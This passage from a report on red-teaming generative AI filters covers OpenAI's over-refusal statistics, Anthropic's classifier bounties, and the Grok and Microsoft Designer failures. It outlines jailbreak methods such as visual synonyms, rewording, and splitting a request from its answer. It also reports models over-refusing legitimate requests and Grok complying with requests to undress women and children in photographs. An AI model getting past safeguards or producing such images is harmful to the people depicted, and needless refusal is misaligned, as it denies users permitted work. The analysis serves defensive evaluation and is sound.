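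| Test set | Safe share, filters only | Safe share, refusals added | Free of over-refusal, filters only | Free of over-refusal, refusals added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human red-team prompts | 0.955 | 0.971 | 0.941 | 0.856 |
| Automated prompts | 0.969 | 0.975 | 0.899 | 0.830 |
| Real-world scenarios | 0.929 | 0.932 | 0.996 | 0.993 |

On the human prompts, the added refusals cut violating outputs from 4.5% to 2.9% but raised over-refusal from 5.9% to 14.4%. The tradeoff was worse on the automated prompts, where violations fell by 0.6 percentage points and over-refusal rose by 6.9.

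Over-refusal rose most for violent, abusive and hateful imagery, from 8.3% to 20.5% on the human prompts, while violations fell from 8.6% to 4.8%. For erotic content, over-refusal rose only from 8.8% to 11.6%. A likely reason for the difference is that OpenAI's policy on violence depends heavily on context. It generally allows violence in art and fiction, and hateful symbols in teaching or criticism, so a chat model that reacts to the subject alone will refuse many legitimate requests.

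Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how often people ask for forbidden pictures. Let π be the share of requests that violate the policy, and c the number of wrongful refusals the developer would accept to prevent one violating output. If the safe share describes only violating requests and the over-refusal score only acceptable ones, adding the chat model's refusals pays off when

c > (1 − π)/π × (rise in over-refusal)/(fall in violations)

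With the human red-team scores and equal numbers of violating and legitimate requests, c has to exceed 0.085/0.016, or about 5. Real traffic contains a much smaller share of violating requests. With the real-world scores, if one request in 1,000 violated the policy, about 1,000 legitimate users would lose their pictures for each violating picture prevented.

That last figure depends on which requests each score covers, which the card doesn't specify. OpenAI defines the scores only by whether the system produces violating output and whether it refuses a request that the policy allows. If both scores cover every request in the real-world set, the added refusals prevent about one violating picture for each legitimate request they block. Without knowing whether they do, readers can't tell how many legitimate requests are blocked for each violating picture prevented.

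### The lower score on real-world prompts

The real-world scenarios had the lowest safe share of the three sets, 0.929, even though the other two were built to defeat the filters. OpenAI says it drew this set from across its safety categories to reflect actual use, and that the prompts were text only. It doesn't explain the score, say how many prompts it used or break down the results by category.

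A different mix of subjects could explain part of it. With the filters alone, the human red-team prompts scored 0.914 on violent, abusive and hateful imagery and 0.971 on erotic content. A set with three prompts for violent, abusive or hateful imagery for every one for erotic content would score about 0.928, close to the real-world result. But the chat model's refusals barely helped on the real-world set, which reached only 0.932 with them, while the same three-to-one mix would score about 0.959.

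That points to the wording. People with everyday requests probably don't write like attackers, so a chat model that looks for suspicious phrasing would seldom refuse them, whether or not it should. This would explain both the weak effect on safety and the very low over-refusal. Alternatively, OpenAI may have already fixed many of the failures in the human set before it took the final scores, which would have left the adversarial prompts as the easier ones. The first explanation would call for a better filter and the second for new testers. OpenAI could distinguish between them by publishing the mix of subjects and the scores from before the fixes.

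The test set came from OpenAI's safety categories, and most people ask for nothing near them, so the figure doesn't mean that 7% of ordinary users received forbidden pictures. The card also lists a safe share of 0.999 for 25 human prompts about illicit instructions, but the closest values a simple share of 25 can take are 0.96 and 1. The scores may be averages over repeated runs, which would make the number of examples a poor guide to their precision.

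### Over-refusal measured from outside

A developer that measures its own over-refusal also decides which requests count as acceptable. *OVERT* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents an independent test of 4,600 prompts that sound harmful but aren't, such as a request for a tutorial on destroying infrastructure with fireworks in the video game Minecraft. The team used a language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, to write and screen the prompts, and people checked 100 from each of nine categories. In every category, more than 92% of the prompts that Gemini had passed as harmless were in fact harmless. The team then kept the prompts that another model, Chameleon, often refused.

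They ran a sample of 1,800 on five systems, along with 1,785 plainly harmful prompts. The systems that protected better against harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. The rank correlation between the two was 0.898, where 1 would mean that both measures ranked the results identically. Stable Diffusion 3.5, with an open-source image checker attached, refused almost nothing.

DALL·E 3 refused 7.5% of harmless prompts about individual privacy when the researchers used the API and 88% when they used it through ChatGPT. Most of the refusals in ChatGPT must have come from the parts around the generator, so a company that tests the API learns little about what users of the app will experience.

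These rates are far higher than ordinary users would see, because Cheng and colleagues chose prompts likely to be refused. They also used their own definition of harmless. The ChatGPT version refused 91% of the prompts about public figures' privacy, but some of those refusals may have followed OpenAI's policy, since the company was then trying to keep public figures out of DALL·E's pictures altogether. The team also left out prompts that could be used as visual synonyms, such as a baby asleep in red paint. A developer that has just tightened its filters against visual synonyms would therefore have to write its own test of innocent requests for paint and ketchup.

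The correlation doesn't prove that every gain in safety means more acceptable material is wrongly blocked. In OpenAI's test of Sora 2, the filters caught 98.4% of sexual content that used a real person's likeness and wrongly blocked 2.4% of acceptable material. For sexual content that didn't use a real person's likeness, they did worse on both measures, catching 96.0% and wrongly blocking 3.8%. A clearer rule or better training examples can improve both scores, whereas moving a threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Rewording the user's prompt is less promising. When Cheng and colleagues tried it, over-refusal fell, but the new prompt often changed the meaning of the request.

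OpenAI has since published less about over-refusal. Its cards for Images 2.0 and Images 2.5 contain no score for it. OpenAI designed all the prompts in its Images 2.5 test to produce violations, so readers can't tell from the results whether the new model is more likely than the old one to refuse a legitimate request, such as a nurse asking for a diagram of a breast examination.

### Who sets the threshold, and who can delay a launch

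A release threshold is the result a system must reach before the developer will launch it. For the hospital, it might be a leak rate below 1% on new descriptions of clowns and a refusal rate below 3% on a fixed set of harmless requests. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) includes the acceptable level of risk among the questions to settle before testing. If a team hasn't settled it and measures a 1.4% leak rate a week before launch, it can easily persuade itself that anything below 1.5% is acceptable.

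None of OpenAI's cards for GPT-4o image generation, Sora 2, Images 2.0 or Images 2.5 states a maximum rate for leaks or over-refusals. Since OpenAI released the products, the cards show what rates it found acceptable, but not what rates it would have rejected.

The Images 2.5 card comes closest to a standard by comparing the model with its predecessor. OpenAI concludes that the new versions generally perform as well as or better than the old ones, and that the minor regressions aren't statistically significant. This would be a weak release rule, because small tests can't detect modest regressions. If each release leaked a fifth more than the last and the increases went undetected, the leak rate would double in four releases. A fixed limit would eventually stop the drift, as would comparison with a version from several years earlier.

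OpenAI sets thresholds in advance for severe risks. Its Preparedness Framework defines levels of dangerous capability, and reaching the "High" level in biology calls for stronger safeguards. For Images 2.5, OpenAI adapted biology and cybersecurity tests designed for language models. It had the image model draw its reasoning and final answer, then graded only the answer. Neither version crossed a High threshold, but OpenAI applied the biological safeguards anyway. This kind of threshold determines which filters a model needs but doesn't limit how often those filters may fail.

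The cards don't name anyone who could have postponed the launch. OpenAI said in September 2024 that its board's Safety and Security Committee had the authority to delay a release until safety concerns were addressed. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy gave the decision on its most capable models to the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer. Neither arrangement sets a permitted rate for ordinary filter failures, such as letting through violent or sexual pictures. It would help if each card named the person who approved the release and the result that would have changed their mind.

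Developers also differ in what they release about the attacks themselves. Among the six red-teaming exercises that Feffer and colleagues examined, Anthropic published all 38,961 attacks from its test of an early Claude model. OpenAI and DeepMind published only examples for GPT-4 and Gopher, and Anthropic withheld the specifics of its later work on national security. Outsiders can reuse a full set of attacks to test other models, but the attacks alone don't give failure rates, which OpenAI's card for Images 2.5 reports for each subject.

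### Legal duties to test

Few laws in force in 2026 require developers to test their filters before release, and those that do apply to the most powerful models. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them, including by carrying out and documenting adversarial tests. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Under a voluntary code that accompanies the Act, developers decide in advance what level of systemic risk they would accept. California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and to summarise those assessments when they release a new frontier model.

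Neither law sets a pass mark for a content filter. Under either one, a small company could attach a filter to a downloaded image generator and sell the product to a children's hospital without having to stress test it. The British testing defence for abuse imagery, described earlier, would permit tests but not require them. The 2023 US executive order that called for federal guidelines on red teaming set no release threshold either, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

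### Red teaming as security theater

Feffer and colleagues argue that red teaming comes close to security theater, a measure that makes people feel safer without making them much safer, when companies or governments offer it as the answer to every risk. All six exercises they studied found problematic behaviour, and none ended in a decision not to release the model. The developers often didn't say how they had responded to the findings, so outsiders couldn't judge whether a fix had worked. The researchers warn that without this information, red teaming could become little more than a stamp of approval.

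They also found that the conditions of a test shaped its results. Crowdworkers spent only about 30 to 50 minutes on a task, and some kept returning to subjects where harmful outputs were easy to get, which left harder subjects untested. Two other exercises lasted six or seven months. A company could call either kind red teaming. Employees have a conflict of interest that may keep them from ever recommending that the company hold a model back, while outsiders who might recommend it usually can't enforce it.

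Feffer and colleagues found no cancelled launches, but they may have missed some because they searched public reports and news stories, and a company that shelves a model has little reason to publish a report on testing it. Developers can also release a model with some features withheld. OpenAI released GPT-4o's image generator without letting users edit photorealistic pictures of children, and launched Sora 2 without video-to-video generation or text prompts for videos of public figures. These restrictions are consequences of safety work, although the system cards don't show that a red team's findings caused them.

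The complaint about reporting is harder to answer. Developers have good reason to withhold working attacks, but Feffer and colleagues point out that the cost of a test would be fairly safe to publish. They also want reports to name the important risks that nobody tested. At a minimum, they want reports to include the resources used, whether the exercise met criteria for success set beforehand, the repairs that followed, and any other relevant evaluations. The Images 2.5 card describes the safeguards and gives detailed results, but it gives no hours, costs or criteria for success. It is much better than a bare statement that experts tested the model, but it leaves out what readers need to judge how much effort went into the testing.

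Feffer and colleagues object to treating red teaming as a guarantee, but they don't want developers to stop doing it. They accept that companies may use it effectively in private, and they found that in every case it exposed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed.

### The system around the model

Majumdar and colleagues argue more broadly that red teaming began as a way to question plans, in Prussian war games of the early nineteenth century, but that AI companies mostly use it to look for flaws in a model they have already built. They propose that people from several professions challenge the system at seven stages, from conception to retirement, and that this scrutiny cover the users and the organisation as well as the software.

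At the hospital, such a team might ask whether children need to type free text. If they chose from a menu of animals, vehicles and landscapes, no visual synonym could reach the generator, and the developer could skip most of the stress test. A red team that receives a finished text box and a deadline will not suggest this. It might also miss problems that arise after generation, such as one child sending a frightening picture to another.

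OpenAI's practice partly answers this criticism. Its image tests cover the safety stack as well as the model, and the Sora 2 red teamers also attacked safeguards in the product, where videos appear in a social feed with stricter thresholds. But both still test something already built. A wider exercise would also be harder to score, and Feffer and colleagues already find red teaming too loosely defined. For a content filter, it seems better to keep the stress test narrow enough to measure and hold a separate, broader review while its members can still change the design.

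OpenAI doesn't present red teaming as sufficient. Ahmad and colleagues, who cite Feffer's team, warn that a result may no longer apply once the system changes, and that smaller organisations may be unable to afford the work. They also list the risks of harm to testers, the spread of attack methods, and the advantage that early access gives to testers with other interests. They expect the work to get harder as models improve, because making a model fail will take more effort and fewer people will know enough to judge whether an expert-sounding answer is dangerous.

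A developer can reduce most of these limits on testing with money, care and repetition, but the question of who acts on the results needs a different remedy. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that red teaming must be paired with "externally specified thresholds" and accountability for the risks it uncovers. OpenAI published that recommendation in November 2024, but its cards for Images 2.0 and 2.5 report no such threshold for the share of forbidden pictures that may reach users.

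## Limited release, bounties and live use

A developer can first release a system to a small group, see what they make, and repair the filters before letting in more people. Most of these users aren't trying to break anything, so their requests show how often failures occur in ordinary use, which hostile test prompts can't show.

### The DALL·E previews

By 18 May 2022, the trusted users in OpenAI's preview of DALL·E 2 had made more than 3 million images. OpenAI reported that fewer than 0.05% of downloaded or publicly shared images were flagged as possible violations. Human reviewers confirmed that about 30% of the flagged images were violations, and OpenAI deactivated the accounts that made them. At those rates, even if users had downloaded or shared all 3 million images, there would have been fewer than 1,500 flags and at most about 450 confirmed violations.

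These figures measure the precision of the flags, but not their recall. OpenAI already knew that users could get forbidden pictures by describing them visually, and a picture that got past the filters that way might not have been flagged either. The users were also unusual, because OpenAI had chosen them and asked them not to share photorealistic pictures containing faces. That request limited the harm, but it also kept one of the riskiest uses out of the shared pictures OpenAI counted. OpenAI then planned to admit up to 1,000 people a week from its waiting list, so that any new problem would reach a fairly small group first.

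The 2023 trial of DALL·E 3 exposed a more specific weakness in how it handled public figures. OpenAI gave an early version to a small number of users in ChatGPT and on Discord, then analysed more than 100,000 of their requests. About 3,500 of the resulting images, or just under 2.6%, contained public figures, some of whom nobody had named. Red teamers had already found that suggestive descriptions could produce a recognisable person, so the trial mainly showed that public figures were common in real use. OpenAI doesn't say how many of the 3,500 images came from requests without a name.

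OpenAI responded with refusals by the chat model, a longer blocklist of public figures, and a classifier that checked finished images for them. On the synthetic prompts described earlier, the early version drew public figures in 2.5% of images, and the launch version drew them in none.

The result on the riskier prompts from the trial is harder to judge. The launch version refused more than 60% of them, but OpenAI doesn't say how often the early version drew public figures in response. If it did so in 60% of cases, nearly all the refusals were probably justified, but if it did so in 20%, most of them blocked pictures that would have been acceptable.

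A trial like this is weak evidence about determined attackers, because invited users have little reason to attack a system they want to keep using, and the developer knows who they are. To find out what skilled attackers can do, some developers pay people to try to get past the filters.

### A bounty on Anthropic's filters

A bounty is a payment to outsiders who find and report a flaw. AI companies borrowed the practice from software security. The best-documented bounty on content filters tested Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, text filters built to stop its model Claude from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. One filter checked the user's request, and another checked the answer as Claude wrote it and could stop it partway through. Anthropic trained both on synthetic examples generated from written rules about what to allow and what to block.

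*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic invited 405 of 800 applicants to the bounty, and about 183 of them took an active part over two months. Participants received ten forbidden questions. To win the full $15,000 prize, they needed a universal jailbreak, which here meant a single technique that got Claude to answer all ten. An answer counted if it scored at least half as high for detail as answers from a model without safeguards. Anthropic described the system's design to the participants. For most of the programme, it also told them which of their answers had passed and let them try once more, which is more help than a real attacker would get.

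None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions. Nine had answers to more than six, but none had more than five when the graders required as much detail as the unprotected model gave. More than 30 reports contained an answer to the easiest question and only four to the hardest, so a developer that had tested only the hardest could have reported a much more reassuring result. Because participants earned money for partial success, Anthropic still paid out $95,000 in total.

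Anthropic's claim of "over 3,000 hours" of testing is cautious. Sharma and colleagues' central estimate, based on usage logs, was 4,720 hours, with a 90% range of 3,242 to 7,417. They also reran a tenth of the participants' prompts with different protections in place. The filters provided nearly all the protection against these attacks, which succeeded about 16% of the time against a model with no safety training and 14% against one trained to refuse. Adding the filter on requests cut this to 2%, and adding the filter on answers cut it to 0.5%.

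One report seemed to win. Anthropic investigated and found that a software error had let up to 128 tokens (short pieces of text) reach the participant after the filter had correctly flagged the answer. Testing the filter by itself would have missed this error.

The bounty is seriously limited as evidence about a usable product, because the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website, and filters that refuse so much are much harder to get past. Anthropic later built milder filters against chemical weapons, which raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points and required 23.7% more computation. Claude blocked more than 95% of a set of automated attacks with these filters and 14% without them, but the bounty's participants had not attacked this version.

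### The public demonstration

In February 2025 Anthropic opened a public demonstration in which anyone could try to get past the filters on eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people took part over a week, spending roughly 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. On the third day Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight questions and $20,000 to the first to do it with a universal jailbreak.

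Anthropic ran a jailbreak challenge with HackerOne, which runs bounty programmes. Nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants, one of them a team of two, did so over the next two days. Anthropic judged that one had found a universal jailbreak and that another had come close. According to HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, the other two had used several techniques. Anthropic paid the four winners $55,000.

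If the demonstration had closed after five days, Anthropic could truthfully have reported that thousands of hours of attacks had failed. The number of hours doesn't explain why attackers got past these filters but not the prototype, since the bounty probably involved more hours. The demonstration had different participants and fewer questions, and its filters may have been less strict. It also had an automated grader that told participants how they were doing, whereas a real attacker would have to follow the model's instructions to find out whether they worked.

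The grader refused to grade about 1% of all submissions, and 10% of submissions for one question, perhaps because the material looked dangerous. Most people whose answers it refused to grade tried again. Anthropic estimates that a better grader would have changed the outcome for 0.26% of all submissions.

The software developer Simon Willison objected to the rule for winning the original bounty, arguing that a technique that answered only some of the questions would still have shown worrying gaps. Sharma and colleagues defend the rule on the grounds that making a weapon takes many steps and that a novice can't tell which answers are wrong. If an attacker needed ten detailed answers and had an independent 60% chance of getting each, the chance of getting all ten would be 0.6%. In the bounty, no participant got fully detailed answers to more than six of the ten questions, even with all their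 reports combined.

This defence is reasonable for weapons but doesn't apply to most image filters. A single fake nude of a classmate does its full harm whether or not the same trick works for gore. A bounty on an image filter should therefore pay for one forbidden picture if the tester can reproduce it.

### The 2026 successor

In further testing, Anthropic found that an exchange could get past its filters if the request and the answer each looked harmless alone, because one filter checked requests and the other checked answers. Image services have the same problem when they check a photograph and an editing instruction separately. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a replacement that evaluates the answer together with the request. A check that takes very little compute monitors Claude's internal activity during every exchange and sends suspicious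 exchanges, about 5.5% of traffic, to a larger classifier.

The table compares four designs that Anthropic's paid testers attacked. A bypass is high-risk if it got the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model.

| Design | Attempts | High-risk bypasses | Bypasses per 100,000 attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request and answer judged separately | 695,000 | 13 | 1.87 | 0.073% |
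| Judged together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.89 | 0.038% |
| Judged together, in two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0.88 | 0.036% |
| Final version, with the internal check | 198,000 | 1 | 0.51 | 0.050% |

No bounty participant found a universal jailbreak for the final version in about 1,736 hours. It also had the lowest rate of bypasses, but that rate is based on only one bypass in 198,000 attempts. If the final version had been as weak as the oldest design, testers would have found about four on average, and there would still have been a 12% chance of finding one or none. The comparison is also weaker because the designs protected different Claude models and the bounty's terms changed over time.

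The new filters refuse less often, but the size of the drop depends on the comparison. Anthropic says that refusals fell by 87%, from 0.38% with its 2025 filters to 0.05%. The older design in the table, which Anthropic rebuilt for this comparison, refused only 0.073%, so the new design itself accounts for a much smaller drop. The saving in computing power is clearer, with the final version adding about 1% to the computing power needed to run Claude.

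According to a footnote in the study, bounty participants found no universal jailbreak for the two-stage design, but experts working outside the bounty did, with substantial effort and automated tools. A developer that relied on the bounty alone would have thought the design was safer than it was.

### Bounties without published results

In the spring of 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) tested biological safeguards by offering $25,000 for a single prompt that got the model to answer five questions in a new chat without triggering moderation. In July OpenAI (2026) turned this into a continuing private programme and doubled the reward to $50,000. Participants must sign a non-disclosure agreement. The announcement doesn't give the number of participants, hours or successes, so OpenAI may have raised the reward because nobody had won or because it wanted more applicants.

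Public contests may produce more open evidence. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that Gray Swan, the company behind the safety tracker mentioned earlier, relaunched its contest in October with $300,000 in prizes for getting past the safeguards of leading companies' models. Readers can infer little about safety from the prize money unless the organisers also publish how many people tried and how long they spent.

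### Two failures in image services

In January 2024, fake sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift spread on the social network X. People had made such pictures with Microsoft Designer, an image generator based on DALL·E 3, and had shared ways of rewording requests that its filters would otherwise have blocked. Microsoft tightened the filters within days. But in March, Shane Jones, a Microsoft engineer, told US regulators that the company's Copilot Designer tool still produced violent and sexualised pictures, and Microsoft blocked more terms.

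Around the start of 2026, X users asked Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress women in photographs or put them in bikinis. The requests were in plain words and took no special skill, and Grok often complied. Some of the photographs showed children. The main fault was a missing or very weak safeguard, since a filter that enforced a rule against such edits should have caught requests this direct.

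On 9 January, X restricted Grok's image tools on the network to paying users, which meant fewer people could make the pictures, but paying users still could. Five days later it announced a block on edits that put real people in revealing clothing. When Reuters journalists tested Grok afterwards with photographs of themselves and colleagues, it still produced some sexualised pictures, even when they said the person had not consented.

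To find the gaps in Designer's filter, a developer would have needed testers who kept inventing new descriptions, but one plain request in each forbidden category would have revealed the fault in Grok.

### Responding to a live bypass

Anthropic built Claude Fable 5 with strong filters against misuse for cyberattacks. More than 1,000 hours of testing before its release produced no universal jailbreak, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*. In June 2026, days after the release, researchers at Amazon found a way to get the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

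Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) recounts what followed. Fable 5 came out on 9 June. On 12 June the US government, which had learned of the Amazon report, imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. It trained a new classifier on the reported behaviour and restored access on 1 July. The classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, a regression result that doesn't measure how well it blocks other techniques. It also flags more harmless programming requests.

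Anthropic argues that the bypass was minor because several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. Its filters deliberately block some requests that are probably harmless, so that an attacker who gets slightly past the boundary still doesn't reach anything dangerous. Anthropic calls this a safety margin. The children's hospital could add a safety margin by blocking all circus performers, so that a description that narrowly evaded the filter would produce an acrobat instead of a clown. The filter would then also block children's harmless requests for acrobats.

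Developers usually respond to misuse without taking the product offline. They monitor traffic, investigate accounts that repeatedly trigger the filters, and ban users who seem to be attacking the service. For Images 2.5, OpenAI uses the image monitor's judgements in its checks for repeated biological misuse. It also adds an invisible watermark and information about the image's origin to its pictures. These marks can help investigators identify which company's system made a forbidden picture that is already circulating, though they don't block such pictures.

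People can't do all this checking at the scale of a current service. If 0.05% of the 4 billion images that people make with OpenAI's tools each week were flagged for review, reviewers would have 2 million images to check. At ten seconds each, that would take about 140 people working full time. If only 30% were real violations, as in the DALL·E 2 preview, 1.4 million of the flags would be false. A service that automatically banned every flagged account would punish more than two innocent users for every guilty one, so the developer needs a more precise check before a ban.

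To update a filter quickly, developers start with a few confirmed examples, which a language model can expand into new training data. Anthropic's written rules speed this up because a model can generate new training examples as soon as someone changes a rule. Anthropic left the filters unchanged throughout the week-long February demonstration, so the test didn't measure how quickly the company could have blocked the first winner's attack.

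Developers also have to decide which reports to handle first. In July 2026 Anthropic published a draft 0-to-4 scale for cybersecurity bypasses. It adds up scores for how far the bypass takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how little effort an attack takes, and how easily others can find the technique. Reviewers can raise the resulting level but not lower it. If existing tools offer the same capability, the bypass gets the lowest level regardless of the other scores.

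That last rule would be a mistake for many image filters. A fake nude made with one service harms the person shown even if ten other services could have made it. For pictures of real people, a developer could keep the scores for effort and discoverability but replace the capability score with one for the severity of harm to the victim.

### Protection for outside testers

An outside researcher who tests a filter without permission sends forbidden requests and may break the terms of service, much as an attacker does, and live monitoring is designed to catch them both. The researcher can lose an account, which may also hold unrelated work, and may fear a lawsuit for reporting a flaw the company would prefer to keep quiet. Jones, though a Microsoft employee, reported a weakness in DALL·E 3's safeguards weeks before the Swift images spread, and later said that Microsoft's lawyers had told him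 to take down a public letter about it. OpenAI disputed that the technique got past its safeguards.

Researchers therefore ask for a safe harbour, a promise that a company won't sue or ban people who test in good faith and responsibly report what they find. NIST's draft guidance advises developers to consider such waivers for their own red teams. The case for extending them to outsiders is that invited testers miss things, as shown by the experts who broke Anthropic's two-stage design.

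Existing bounties offer only part of this protection. The company chooses which subjects they cover, and the programmes described here mostly concern weapons and cyberattacks. They would not cover a researcher who wanted to check whether an image service undresses women. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* is meant to give people one legitimate channel for reporting jailbreaks that are already public, but it focuses mainly on universal jailbreaks of the filters against weapons. Depending on its terms, a non-disclosure agreement can also prevent a tester from warning others when a fix fails.

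Developers also have reasonable concerns. Anyone caught making forbidden pictures could claim to be a researcher, so a broad exemption would make bans less effective. A tester might publish a working technique before the company can repair the filter, or try the technique on photographs of people who never agreed. Some reports are also wrong. When an outside researcher claimed in June 2026 to have broken Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic replied that the model hadn't produced some of the outputs and that the rest contained only general, publicly available information, as Kovacs reported in SecurityWeek. Outsiders can't easily settle such a dispute without access to the logs.

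Registration could address most of these concerns. Researchers would tell the company in advance which accounts they would use and what they would study. They would use only their own photographs or those of people who agreed, and give the company a fixed period to repair a fault before publishing. The company would promise not to ban the registered accounts for these tests. It could still cheat by applying stricter filters to them, so researchers would need to repeat a few tests from ordinary accounts, which the company would also promise not to ban once researchers disclosed them. Tests that might produce child abuse images would still need the kind of authorisation that Britain is setting up.
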